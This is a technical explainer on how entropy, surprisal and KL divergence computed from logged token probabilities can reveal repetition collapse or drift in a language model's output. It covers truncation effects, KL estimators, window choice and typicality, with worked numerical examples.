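# Entropy collapse and KL divergence as signs that a language model's next-token predictions have failed

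## What a language model predicts, and two ways the prediction fails

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every possible token. Chatbots and coding assistants generate text by picking a token based on these probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again. Engineers can record the probabilities as the model writes and compute two quantities from them as evidence when an output looks wrong. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the possible tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one prediction differs from another.

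### From a prefix to the next token

A language model predicts tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at tens of thousands of tokens, up to about a hundred thousand. The prefix is all the tokens before the predicted one, including the prompt. The network condenses the prefix into a single vector and takes the dot product of that vector with each vocabulary token's own vector. The result is that token's score, called its logit.

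Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

q(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

A toy vocabulary of four tokens might have logits 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.69. Their exponentials are 8, 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 16, so the next-token distribution is (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125). Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, even if the token would be an absurd continuation.

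The software then chooses a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Most systems adjust the probabilities before sampling. One adjustment, temperature, divides every logit by a number t before the softmax. Values of t below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. At t = 0.5, the toy distribution becomes (0.727, 0.182, 0.045, 0.045).

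Truncation removes improbable tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities total at least p. In the toy distribution, top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two tokens, at 0.667 and 0.333, and top-p with p = 0.8 keeps three. The argument for truncation is that a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and the model gives them too much probability in total. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution.

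The software adds each token it picks to the prefix, and the model uses the longer prefix to predict the next token. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token in it. Ordinary generation never deletes a token, so one odd token influences every later prediction, and a small error can lead to a larger one.

### Surprisal, entropy and log loss

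The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/1000 has about 10. (Many papers use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, equals 1.44 bits.) Entropy is the surprisal to expect on average if the next token comes from the distribution itself:

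H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

The entropy of the toy distribution is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3, or 1.75 bits. Entropy can be computed before the token is drawn, but surprisal depends on which token is drawn. Surprisal minus entropy at one position is the excess surprisal, which averages out to zero over many positions if the tokens are drawn from the recorded distribution. That condition fails if the software truncates the distribution before sampling but records the untruncated probabilities.

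Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the model's average surprisal on text that it did not write. Perplexity is 2 raised to the log loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Researchers also report perplexity for text that a model generated itself, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

KL divergence compares two distributions over the same tokens. It averages the log ratio of their probabilities, and the first distribution supplies the weights:

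KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. For whole outputs from two models, it is the sum of the next-token KL divergences at all positions, averaged over the prefixes that the first model produces. Researchers have to estimate this sum from samples because there are infinitely many possible outputs (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*).

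### Why log loss has a floor

Let P be the distribution of the source, say human writers, and Q the model's. The surprisal of a token under the model splits into two parts:

log₂ [1/Q(x)] = log₂ [1/P(x)] + log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

Averaging both sides over tokens from the source gives the identity on which much of the later analysis rests:

log loss = H(P) + KL(P, Q)

A model's expected log loss equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence of the model's distribution from it. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives this for whole texts, and *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves it for next-token distributions, averaged over prefixes. The entropy is a property of the source, so training can't reduce it, and only the KL divergence measures the model's error. Since nobody knows the true distribution of human text, an engineer normally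 sees only the sum and must guess at the two terms. A high log loss can come from a poor model or from a passage that no model could have predicted.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the entropy of English text at about 0.71 bits per byte, based on many models' scores for 10,000 text chunks. KL divergence, which has no upper limit, was about 0.1 bits per byte between small models that differed only in their random starting point. The median between randomly paired models of any type was 2.2 bits per byte. A token usually covers several bytes, so these figures can't be compared with per-token values without conversion.

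Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that once ordinary next-token training has settled, the model's average entropy on its training data equals its log loss there. Training could multiply all the logits by a number slightly above or below 1, but at an optimum no such change lowers the loss, which requires the two averages to be equal. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed the match in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, where developers train further on chosen examples. A model that cannot learn its data well therefore ends up uncertain on average rather than overconfident. The proof covers text from the training data but not prefixes that the model wrote itself, and other training objectives can push entropy below this level.

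### A single token is weak evidence

To compare a prediction with the one token that actually followed, an engineer can treat that token as a one-point distribution, with probability 1 on it and 0 on all others. The KL divergence then reduces to a single term, log₂ [1/q(x)], which is the token's surprisal. This matches the log-loss identity, because a one-point distribution has zero entropy and so the log loss equals the KL divergence. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) uses the same reduction with two different targets, the token that the model sampled and the token in the correct text.

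A KL divergence of 10 bits against a single continuation means only that one token with a probability near 1/1000 came up. This happens regularly in healthy sampling. If rare tokens have a combined probability of 1/1000 at each of 1,000 positions, about 63 percent of outputs will contain at least one. Even if the toy distribution were exactly right, the KL divergence from each observed token would average 1.75 bits, which is the entropy of that distribution. Before calling a high value a failure, the engineer needs a run of such tokens, surprisals that stay above the entropy, or a second distribution to compare with the first.

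### A collapse looks small from one side

Here the toy distribution, P, serves as a healthy reference, and Q is the prediction of a model that has put nearly all the probability on the first token. The entropy of P is 1.75 bits, and the entropy of Q is about 0.03 bits.

| Token | P | Q | Term in KL(P, Q), bits | Term in KL(Q, P), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.997 | −0.498 | 0.993 |
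| Second | 0.25 | 0.001 | 1.991 | −0.008 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.871 | −0.007 |
| Fourth | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.871 | −0.007 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3.235 | 0.971 |

KL(P, Q) is about 3.24 bits and KL(Q, P) about 0.97. KL(P, Q) averages over tokens that the reference would produce, and Q gives almost no probability to half of those. KL(Q, P) averages over tokens that the collapsed model produces, which are nearly always the first token. The reference gives that token a probability of one half, and the other three tokens hardly affect the sum. If Q's three small probabilities fall to one in a million each, KL(P, Q) rises to 8.2 bits, while KL(Q, P) levels off at 1 bit.

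This ceiling holds in general. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, shows that when a distribution reproduces only one component of a mixture, the KL divergence from that distribution to the mixture is minus the logarithm of the component's weight, and the missing components add nothing. The divergence therefore depends heavily on which token the model collapses onto. If Q had put its 0.997 on the fourth token, which the reference gives only 0.125, KL(Q, P) would be 2.96 bits. An alarm that uses only this direction of KL will be least sensitive to a collapse onto a token the reference already favours, which is also the collapse that looks most natural in the text.

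Machine-learning papers call the two directions of KL divergence forward and reverse. In distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution and reverse KL averages over the student's. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL usually pushes the student to cover everything to which the teacher assigns high probability, while reverse KL lets the student concentrate on one likely option. Which direction is called forward depends on which model is being trained, so writing out the order of the two distributions is safer.

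Truncation gives the removed tokens a probability of zero, so the KL divergence from the full distribution to the truncated one is infinite even though the system is working as designed. The divergence from the truncated distribution to the full one is 0.42 bits for the toy distribution cut to two tokens.

### Collapse and divergence

Holtzman and colleagues showed that the choice of decoding method alone can produce either failure. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, generate 5,000 continuations of web page openings, each up to 200 tokens long, and measured their perplexity under the same model. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, or 3.6 bits per token. Greedy decoding gave 1.50, about 0.6 bits, and 74 percent of its passages ended in a repeating phrase, compared with 0.28 percent of the human ones. Sampling from the full distribution gave 22.73, about 4.5 bits, and the text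 tended to become incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the sampler drawing too many unlikely tokens, which produced prefixes from which the model could not return to ordinary prose. The figures should not be applied to current models, but they illustrate how perplexity falls below that of human text in the first failure and rises above it in the second.

**Collapse** occurs when a model puts almost all of its probability on a single next token at many positions in a row, so entropy stays near zero. One near-certain position is not collapse, because spelling or grammar determines many tokens. Even a long near-certain stretch may be legitimate, as when the model copies a passage the user asked for. The best-known harmful case is a repetition loop.

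**Divergence**, or more plainly drift, is a failure in which the output moves away from what a reference would produce and stays away, so its surprisal under the reference remains above normal. The text becomes incoherent, and the model's own entropy often rises too. KL divergence, by contrast, is a measurement, and it can also be large in a collapse, as the four-token example shows.

Human ratings give some support to the idea that text can fail by being too predictable or not predictable enough. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) collected ratings of English stories and summaries, and found that the best-rated texts had a total surprisal close to the model's entropy. The worst-rated texts mostly had a lower surprisal, so the evidence is stronger for the first failure than for the second. Neither failure has much to do with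 whether the text is false. As Aboulalaâ stresses, high probability means that text is typical, not that it is correct, and a model can state an error with ordinary entropy.

"Typical" in turn needs a reference. Tokens drawn from the collapsed Q have an average surprisal of 0.03 bits under Q, exactly its entropy, so by its own standard the stuck model is behaving as expected. Under P the same tokens average about 1 bit where 1.75 would be normal, and the anomaly appears. Four references serve in practice:

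- The model's own prediction shows whether the drawn tokens were as improbable as their recorded probabilities imply, the question to which the typical set belongs.
- Healthy outputs, from the same model on similar prompts, supply the normal range of entropy and surprisal for the task.
- Human text shows whether long outputs are more or less predictable than what people write.
- A second copy of the model, which reads the same tokens, shows whether the software computed the probabilities that the model should have given.

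## Recording probabilities and computing entropy, surprisal and KL divergence

Later tests can use only what the software stored while the model was generating text. At each position, it should store the chosen token, its probability, and the entropy of the next-token distribution over the full vocabulary. It should also store the exact prompt tokens and the sampling settings: temperature, top-k, top-p and any penalty on tokens that have already appeared.

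Storing every complete distribution is rarely practical. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per logit, an output of 1,000 tokens would take up 200 megabytes. Entropy reduces each distribution to one number, and the software can compute it directly from the logits:

H = [ln Σ_u exp(z_u) − Σ_v q(v) z_v] / ln 2

For the toy logits 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.69, this is (2.77 − 1.56) / 0.693, or 1.75 bits as before.

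### Before and after the sampling settings

Each position has two distributions. The raw distribution comes straight from the model's logits. The software then applies penalties, temperature and truncation to get the sampling distribution, and draws the token from that. The two can differ a lot, so a log that isn't labeled with which one it holds is easy to misread.

An engineer needs the sampling distribution to test whether improbable tokens are only due to chance. Suppose top-k sampling keeps only the first two tokens of the toy distribution and rescales their probabilities to 0.667 and 0.333. These tokens have surprisals of 1 and 2 bits under the raw probabilities, so the average surprisal is 1.33 bits, while the raw entropy is 1.75 bits. The excess surprisal averages −0.42 bits per token, or about −417 bits over 1,000 tokens, even though the model is working normally. The average surprisal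 and the entropy are both 0.92 bits under the sampling probabilities, so the excess averages zero.

Only the entropy of the raw distribution shows whether the model itself has collapsed to near certainty. Greedy decoding leaves one token at each position, so the sampling entropy is zero for any model. A temperature below 1 also lowers entropy, but less severely: at t = 0.5, the toy distribution's entropy falls from 1.75 to 1.19 bits.

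| What to log | Distribution | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens and chosen tokens | Neither | Replaying the text through a second copy of the model |
| Surprisal of the chosen token | Both | Chance test (sampling), comparison with other models (raw) |
| Entropy | Both | Chance test (sampling), collapse (raw) |
| Most probable tokens and their probabilities | Raw | Seeing which continuations competed |
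| Sampling settings and software version | Neither | Reconstructing one distribution from the other |

According to its V1 guide, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, returns raw log probabilities by default, calculated before temperature and penalties are applied. The logprobs-mode setting lets users choose log probabilities or logits, either raw or processed. Processed values include the effects of temperature, top-k and top-p.

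Engineers who have only the raw values can sometimes recover the others. If the software used top-k sampling at temperature t with no penalties, and the log contains at least the k most probable tokens, the sampling probability of a kept token is

s(v) = q(v)^(1/t) / Σ_kept q(u)^(1/t)

Top-p is harder to reconstruct when the software applies temperature first. The cutoff then depends on the adjusted probabilities of the whole vocabulary, including tokens that the log may not contain.

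Raw entropy still depends partly on the sampling settings, because they influence which tokens enter the prefix. The effect may be small in practice. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) used raw probabilities to detect wrong answers to factual questions. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 changed their detector's accuracy score by less than one point out of 100 on one model, Falcon-3-10B. However, the answers were short, and the settings can change more of the prefix in a long output.

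### Entropy from a partial list

Many commercial interfaces return only a few probabilities per position, and some return none for reasoning models. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 most probable tokens at the time of writing. Entropy computed from such a list is likely to be slightly too low, as the paper notes, but the error is bounded.

Let r be the total probability of the unseen tokens, p the smallest probability on the list, V the size of the vocabulary and k the number of tokens on the list. The unseen tokens add the sum of q(v) log₂ [1/q(v)] to the entropy. None of them has a probability above p, so each has a surprisal of at least log₂(1/p). Their probabilities add up to r, which gives the lower bound. The sum is largest when the unseen tokens share r equally, at r/(V − k) each, and this gives the upper bound:

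r log₂(1/p) ≤ unseen entropy ≤ r log₂[(V − k)/r]

With r = 0.05, p = 0.02, k = 20 and V = 100,000, the unseen tokens add between 0.28 and 1.05 bits to the entropy, so the engineer can report the entropy as an interval instead of treating their contribution as zero.

*Entropy Heat-Mapping* (Kaltchenko, 2025) uses a different lower bound, which treats all the unseen tokens as a single token with probability r. Merging outcomes never increases entropy, so the result can't exceed the true value. The merged token adds r log₂(1/r), or 0.22 bits in the example. This bound is closer to the true value than the one based on p only when r is smaller than p. Kaltchenko also requested a longer list on the next call whenever r exceeded 0.1.

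At most positions the gap is negligible. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which has a vocabulary of 131,072, and found that the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001. At that value, the gap is at most about 0.003 bits. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between entropy from the top 20 tokens and entropy over the full vocabulary. A high correlation over ordinary positions does not rule out large errors at the few positions where the model is very uncertain.

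This makes partial lists much better for detecting collapse than for measuring drift. If the top token has a probability of 0.997, the unseen tokens can add at most 0.08 bits. If the 20 listed tokens hold only half the probability and the least likely of them has a probability of 0.01, the unseen tokens add between 3.3 and 8.8 bits. An engineer could tell that the second distribution is broad, but not whether it is getting broader.

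Moslonka and colleagues give a smaller upper bound for software that samples only from the top 50 tokens, because the unseen probability is then spread over far fewer tokens. With 15 tokens listed and r = 0.05, the bound is 0.47 bits. It applies to the truncated distribution, with r measured after truncation. Raw entropy includes the tokens beyond the fiftieth, so the larger bound applies to it.

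Surprisal data can also be incomplete. According to *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a documentation page for an OpenAI programming library, the interface gives a token's log probability only if the token is among the 20 most likely. When the sampler picks a token outside that list, the engineer may know only that its surprisal is at least log₂(1/p), where p is the lowest probability on the list. Dropping such tokens from the average would remove the most surprising ones and make a drifting output look normal. It is safer to record the lower limit and mark the position as incomplete.

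### When KL divergence is infinite

The KL divergence from a full distribution P to its truncated version Q is infinite, because P(x)/Q(x) divides by zero for every removed token.

In the other direction the divergence is finite and easy to predict. Suppose top-p sampling keeps tokens with a combined probability of 0.9. Every kept token then has a truncated probability equal to its full probability divided by 0.9, so all the log ratios are the same:

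KL(truncated, full) = log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits

The same calculation gives a divergence of log₂(1/m) for any truncation, where m is the combined probability of the kept tokens. The divergence depends only on how much probability the software removed, so even a healthy output of 1,000 tokens accumulates about 152 bits if m is 0.9 at each token. An engineer comparing truncated samples with an untruncated reference should allow for this amount before looking for a fault.

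Some programs avoid an infinite divergence by replacing zeros with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. When the removed tokens have a combined probability of 0.1, changing the replacement from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ adds 3.3 bits to the divergence, even though neither distribution has changed. Comparing the raw distributions avoids the problem, as long as the program works with log probabilities, because low-precision arithmetic can round a very small probability to zero.

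When two models each return only a partial list of token probabilities, an engineer can keep the tokens that appear on both lists and merge all the others into one. The KL divergence between the merged distributions is finite as long as the second model's merged token has some probability. Merging never increases KL divergence, so the result is a lower bound that may miss a disagreement among rare tokens.

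### Estimating KL divergence over whole outputs

A program that has both models' full next-token distributions can compute the KL divergence between them exactly at any given prefix. Researchers must use samples to estimate the KL divergence over whole outputs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, too many to sum over.

The plain Monte Carlo estimator draws M outputs from P and averages their log ratios:

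plain estimate = (1/M) Σ ln [P(y)/Q(y)]

KL divergence can be estimated by averaging the log ratio log(P/Q) over M outputs sampled from P. This estimate needs only the two probabilities of each chosen token, so it works even when an interface returns no alternatives. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments, and its variance falls in proportion to 1/M. But the log ratio is negative whenever Q gives an output a higher probability than P does, so a small sample can produce a negative estimate even though KL divergence can't be negative.

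Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out alternatives that aim for lower variance. One averages half the square of the log ratio, which can't be negative but is biased. A second, which reinforcement-learning software now uses widely, adds a correction to the plain estimator. With w = Q(y)/P(y), each sample contributes

ln(1/w) + w − 1

The estimator w − 1 − ln w is never negative, because ln w is never greater than w − 1. It is also unbiased in principle, because the correction w − 1 averages zero under P.

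Schulman's estimator is never negative, but a single rare token can make it very large. Suppose the sampling model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the other model gives it 0.01. The plain estimator gives a value of ln 40, or about 3.7 nats, and Schulman's gives 3.7 + 0.025 − 1, or about 2.7 nats. If the two probabilities are swapped, the plain estimator gives about −3.7 nats and Schulman's gives −3.7 + 40 − 1, or about 35.3 nats.

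A two-token vocabulary shows the effect on an average. Let P be (0.01, 0.99) and Q be (0.4, 0.6), so KL(P, Q) is 0.46 nats. Both estimators average 0.46, but the standard deviation of a single draw is 0.42 for the plain estimator and 3.5 for Schulman's. The rare token has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 100 draws. When it doesn't appear, Schulman's estimator gives 0.11 nats, about a quarter of the true value, and an engineer would have no warning of the error.

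The ratio can become far larger over a whole output because the ratios for each token are multiplied together. One hundred tokens with a ratio of 1.1 each give a combined ratio of almost 14,000. Applying the formula to each token separately and adding the results avoids this growth, but a single token can still contribute 35 nats.

The correction also fails under truncation, because it averages zero only if Q gives no probability to outputs that P can never produce. If P is Q truncated to 90 percent of its probability and renormalized, w is 0.9 for every token that P can produce. The plain estimator gives the true divergence, 0.105 nats, but Schulman's estimator always gives 0.105 + 0.9 − 1, or about 0.005.

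The samples must also come from the distribution named as P. PyTorch's documentation for one implementation of Schulman's formula, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, says that tokens from any other source still give a non-negative number, but that number no longer estimates KL divergence in either direction. This problem arises if tokens are drawn at a temperature of 0.7 but their raw probabilities are entered, or if the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities.

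Amini and colleagues remove part of the randomness instead of correcting for it. Their estimator still draws outputs from P, but at every position it replaces the chosen token's log ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions:

Rao–Blackwellized estimate = (1/M) Σ_outputs Σ_positions KL(P_next, Q_next)

The name comes from a theorem in statistics that replacing an estimate with its average, given part of the data, leaves its expected value unchanged and can't increase its variance. Here the known part is the prefix, and the average runs over all possible next tokens. In the two-token example, every draw gives exactly 0.46 nats. For longer outputs some variance remains, because the sampled prefixes still differ. The estimate can't be negative, since every term is a KL divergence.

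Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2. Their reference model was a version fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews, and they trained a second version to write positive reviews. They took 512 prompts of 2 to 8 tokens and sampled 4,000 continuations of each from the second model. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimates when each uses 1, 5 or 10 continuations.

| Estimator | Average, nats | SD, 1 output | SD, 5 outputs | SD, 10 outputs |
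|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Schulman | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator reduced the standard deviation by about a third, roughly as much as doubling the number of outputs would with the plain estimator. Schulman's estimator had a standard deviation about 16 times as large as the plain estimator's and an average that was too low. Amini and colleagues attribute the high variance to rare negative reviews, which the positive model almost never generates but which are likely under the reference model. They attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing the ratio. Another possible cause, illustrated by the two-token example, is that the rare outputs that would have raised the average did not appear often enough.

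Multiplying Schulman's correction by a number chosen to minimise the variance brought the average back to 6.76, but the standard deviation was no lower than the plain estimator's. A fourth method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each distinct output by the inverse of its chance of appearing in the sample, gave no improvement either.

The experiment used one small model and one task, so the sizes of these differences may not hold for larger systems. The theorem still applies to them, so the Rao–Blackwellized estimator is preferable whenever both full distributions are available. It requires a sum over the vocabulary at each position, but producing the logits already takes computation on that scale. When only the chosen token's two probabilities are available, the plain estimator is the safer choice for monitoring, and a negative estimate is a useful sign that the sample is small.

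### Choosing a window

Values at single positions are too noisy to show a sustained failure, so engineers usually average entropy or surprisal over a moving window. If surprisals were independent and had a standard deviation of 3 bits, the standard deviation of their average would be 0.75 bits over 16 tokens and 0.38 bits over 64. Neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so the averages are usually noisier than this.

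Longer windows respond more slowly. Suppose surprisal rises by 2 bits when a failure begins, and the engineer wants to detect a 1-bit rise in the windowed average. A 64-token window reaches that level after about 32 tokens, while a 2,048-token window needs about 1,024. Averaging over the whole output is slower still, because all the normal text before the failure dilutes the change.

Published window lengths differ widely because the tasks differ. Kaltchenko used entropy to find mistakes in GPT-4o's transcriptions of scanned mathematical pages. Windows of one token split a single mistake into several alerts, and windows of 20 tokens merged separate mistakes, so he chose 10. His evidence was informal, since he used 12 pages at three resolutions and did not measure the rate of missed errors or false alarms.

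*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) used windows of 2,048 tokens to stop unpromising chains of reasoning early. Its score is confidence rather than entropy. Confidence averages the surprisals of the few most probable tokens with equal weights. Over all four tokens, the toy distribution has a confidence of 2.25 bits, and the collapsed version, with 0.997 on the first token, has 7.5 bits. Confidence keeps rising as the alternatives become less likely, even when entropy is already close to zero. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used the same method with 64-token windows because its problems needed shorter answers.

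No window length is best for every measure or data set. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) varied the window length for a score based on the least confident parts of an answer. On three sets of test questions, the score got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the windows grew, then improved again. An engineer who tried only two or three lengths could easily have misjudged the trend.

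An engineer can judge an output by its overall mean or by its most extreme window. The mean can miss a short failure in a long output. The extreme is more sensitive, but it depends on the output's length, because an output with more windows is more likely to cross a threshold by chance. If a healthy window crosses a threshold once in 1,000 times and the windows are independent, an output with 10 windows crosses it about 1 percent of the time and an output with 100 windows about 10 percent. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) notes that an output shorter than the window has only one window, so its extreme is the same as its mean. Thresholds should therefore come from healthy outputs of similar length.

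The maximum over single tokens measures the largest spike in uncertainty, which Moslonka and colleagues argue can reveal a wrong answer even if uncertainty is low in the rest of the text. They combined average and maximum contributions to entropy in a trained detector and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. It scored between 82.0 and 85.8 on four models, compared with 74.6 to 81.4 for average entropy alone, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The detector also learned separate weights for the first, second and later candidates, so the gain can't be credited to the maximum alone.

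Collapse and drift both last for many tokens, so windowed means are the better starting point for finding them. The window with the lowest mean raw entropy is a possible collapse, and the window with the highest mean surprisal under the reference is possible drift. Using the maximum surprisal of a single token would flag drift whenever healthy sampling produced one rare token. Requiring low entropy at every position in a window would miss a loop with one uncertain token per cycle, whereas the mean can stay low despite that token. For example, a 50-token window with 49 entropies of 0.03 bits and one of 5 bits has a mean of only 0.13 bits.

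Short windows make that distinction harder to see. In a 10-token window, the same uncertain token would raise the mean to 0.53 bits. Because the log holds every position, the engineer can compute means over several window lengths without choosing one in advance. Updating a moving average takes one addition and one subtraction per token, so tracking two or three lengths adds almost no computation.

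## Testing whether improbable tokens are only chance

An engineer who finds an improbable token first needs to know how often healthy sampling produces one like it. Suppose that at every position, the tokens with probabilities below 0.001 have a combined probability of 1 percent. A healthy output of 400 tokens will contain four such tokens on average. About 2 percent of these outputs will contain none, and a little under 1 percent will contain ten or more.

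The number of rare tokens to expect by chance depends on their combined probability, not on how rare the drawn one is. If 50,000 tokens equally share a combined probability of 1 percent, each has a probability of 1 in 5 million and a surprisal of about 22 bits, but one of them still appears about once every 100 tokens. An engineer who looked only at the drawn token's probability would mistake this 1-in-100 event for a 1-in-5-million event.

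In a real output, the combined probability changes from one position to the next, so the expected count is its sum over all positions. This also works when only the most probable tokens are listed at each position. If the probabilities outside the top 20 add up to 6 over a whole output, about six of the drawn tokens should come from outside the top 20. The standard deviation of that count is at most the square root of 6, or about 2.4, so 25 such tokens would be very hard to explain by chance.

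Counting needs a cutoff for what is rare and ignores everything above it. A test based on surprisal uses every token.

### Why average surprisal approaches average entropy

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that the average surprisal of a long output approaches the average entropy of the distributions that produced its tokens. Let p_n be the next-token distribution at position n and y_n the token drawn from it. For an output of N tokens, they define:

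average surprisal: l = (1/N) Σ log₂ [1/p_n(y_n)]

average entropy: h = (1/N) Σ H(p_n)

log-deviation: λ = (1/N) √[Σ λ²(p_n)]

Here λ(p) is the standard deviation of the surprisal of a token drawn from p. The theorem is that for any margin ε, however small, the probability that l and h differ by more than ε goes to zero as N grows. Information theorists call results of this type asymptotic equipartition properties. The proof has four steps:

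1. The excess surprisal at each position averages zero, whatever tokens came before. *AEM* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, puts this as an identity: total surprisal equals total entropy plus a martingale that starts at zero. A martingale is a running total whose expected change at each step is zero, given everything that has happened so far.
2. Excess surprisals at different positions are uncorrelated. Once the prefix is known, the running total is a fixed number and the next excess still averages zero, so their product averages zero too. The variance of the total is therefore the sum of the expected variances at the individual positions.
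3. If no surprisal exceeds some limit L, each variance is at most L², and the variance of l − h is at most L²/N.
4. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity lands more than k standard deviations from its mean with a probability of at most 1/k². The probability that l and h differ by more than ε is therefore at most L²/(Nε²), which goes to zero.

The limit L requires every nonzero token probability to stay above some floor. Mudireddy and colleagues suggest 10⁻¹⁰, or about 33 bits of surprisal, and consider this easy for any practical model to satisfy. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) supports the assumption: a softmax model has such a floor if its parameters stay within a closed, bounded range. The proof could also work without a floor, because the variance of surprisal is at most the sum of p(log₂ p)² over the vocabulary. Each term goes to zero as p does,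 so a finite vocabulary keeps the variance bounded.

With L = 33, N = 400 and ε = 1 bit, the final bound on the probability is 2.7, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A practical test has to use the actual variances instead of the worst case.

### Typical and locally typical outputs

The proof does not require entropy to settle at a particular value. A coding assistant's entropy might be 0.1 bits per token while it writes boilerplate and 3 bits while it writes a comment. The proof compares each token's surprisal with the entropy of the distribution that token was drawn from, so the jump from 0.1 to 3 bits raises the expected surprisal and the entropy equally.

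The classical definition of the typical set is more restrictive. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) explains that it starts from an entropy rate, the entropy per token of an endless sequence. A sequence is typical if its average surprisal per token lies within ε of that rate. If the toy distribution (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) applies at every position, the rate is 1.75 bits. Roughly 2⁷⁰⁰ of the 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 400-token outputs are then typical, a tiny fraction that holds nearly all the probability.

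This definition requires a process to be stationary, meaning the same rules apply at every position, and ergodic, meaning one long sample is enough to estimate its long-run averages. A model that can end its text isn't ergodic, because no other token can follow the end token. Meister and colleagues also note in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that most neural language models aren't stationary, because their predictions can depend on arbitrarily long prefixes. An entropy rate may therefore not exist.

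Mudireddy and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the entropy rate with the output's own average entropy. The price is that "typical" no longer compares an output with the model's other outputs. For outputs of a fixed length, *AEM* splits the difference into two parts:

total surprisal − its expected value = (total entropy along this output − expected total surprisal) + total excess surprisal

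The part in brackets is large if the model's predictions along the output were unusually certain or uncertain. The total excess surprisal depends on chance in sampling the tokens, and it is the only part that the equipartition result limits.

Under either definition, the most probable output is usually not typical. Meister and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most likely result of 100 flips is 100 heads, but its surprisal is 0.74 bits per flip, below the entropy of 0.97 bits. Mudireddy and colleagues use a two-token model that repeats its previous token with probability 0.9, so its entropy is always 0.47 bits per token. Repeating one token forever has an average surprisal of 0.15 bits, and alternating between the two has an average of 3.3 bits. Both are atypical because a typical output switches tokens about 10 percent of the time.

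*Locally Typical Sampling* also introduces the locally typical set, in which every token must have a surprisal within ε of the entropy at its position. Membership in this set is a poor test of whether improbable tokens are only chance. With ε = 1 bit, the third and fourth tokens of the toy distribution are too surprising, and the probability that a 400-token output contains neither is about 10⁻⁵⁰. Practically every healthy output is therefore outside the set. Nearly all healthy outputs are still typical, because typicality depends on the average surprisal, in which high and low values cancel.

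Meister and colleagues prove that locally typical outputs are also typical in the classical sense if all tokens come independently from the same distribution, but they say that no strong relationship holds in general. Locally typical outputs are always typical when measured against their own average entropy, because if each token's surprisal is within ε of the entropy of its prediction, the average surprisal is within ε of the average entropy.

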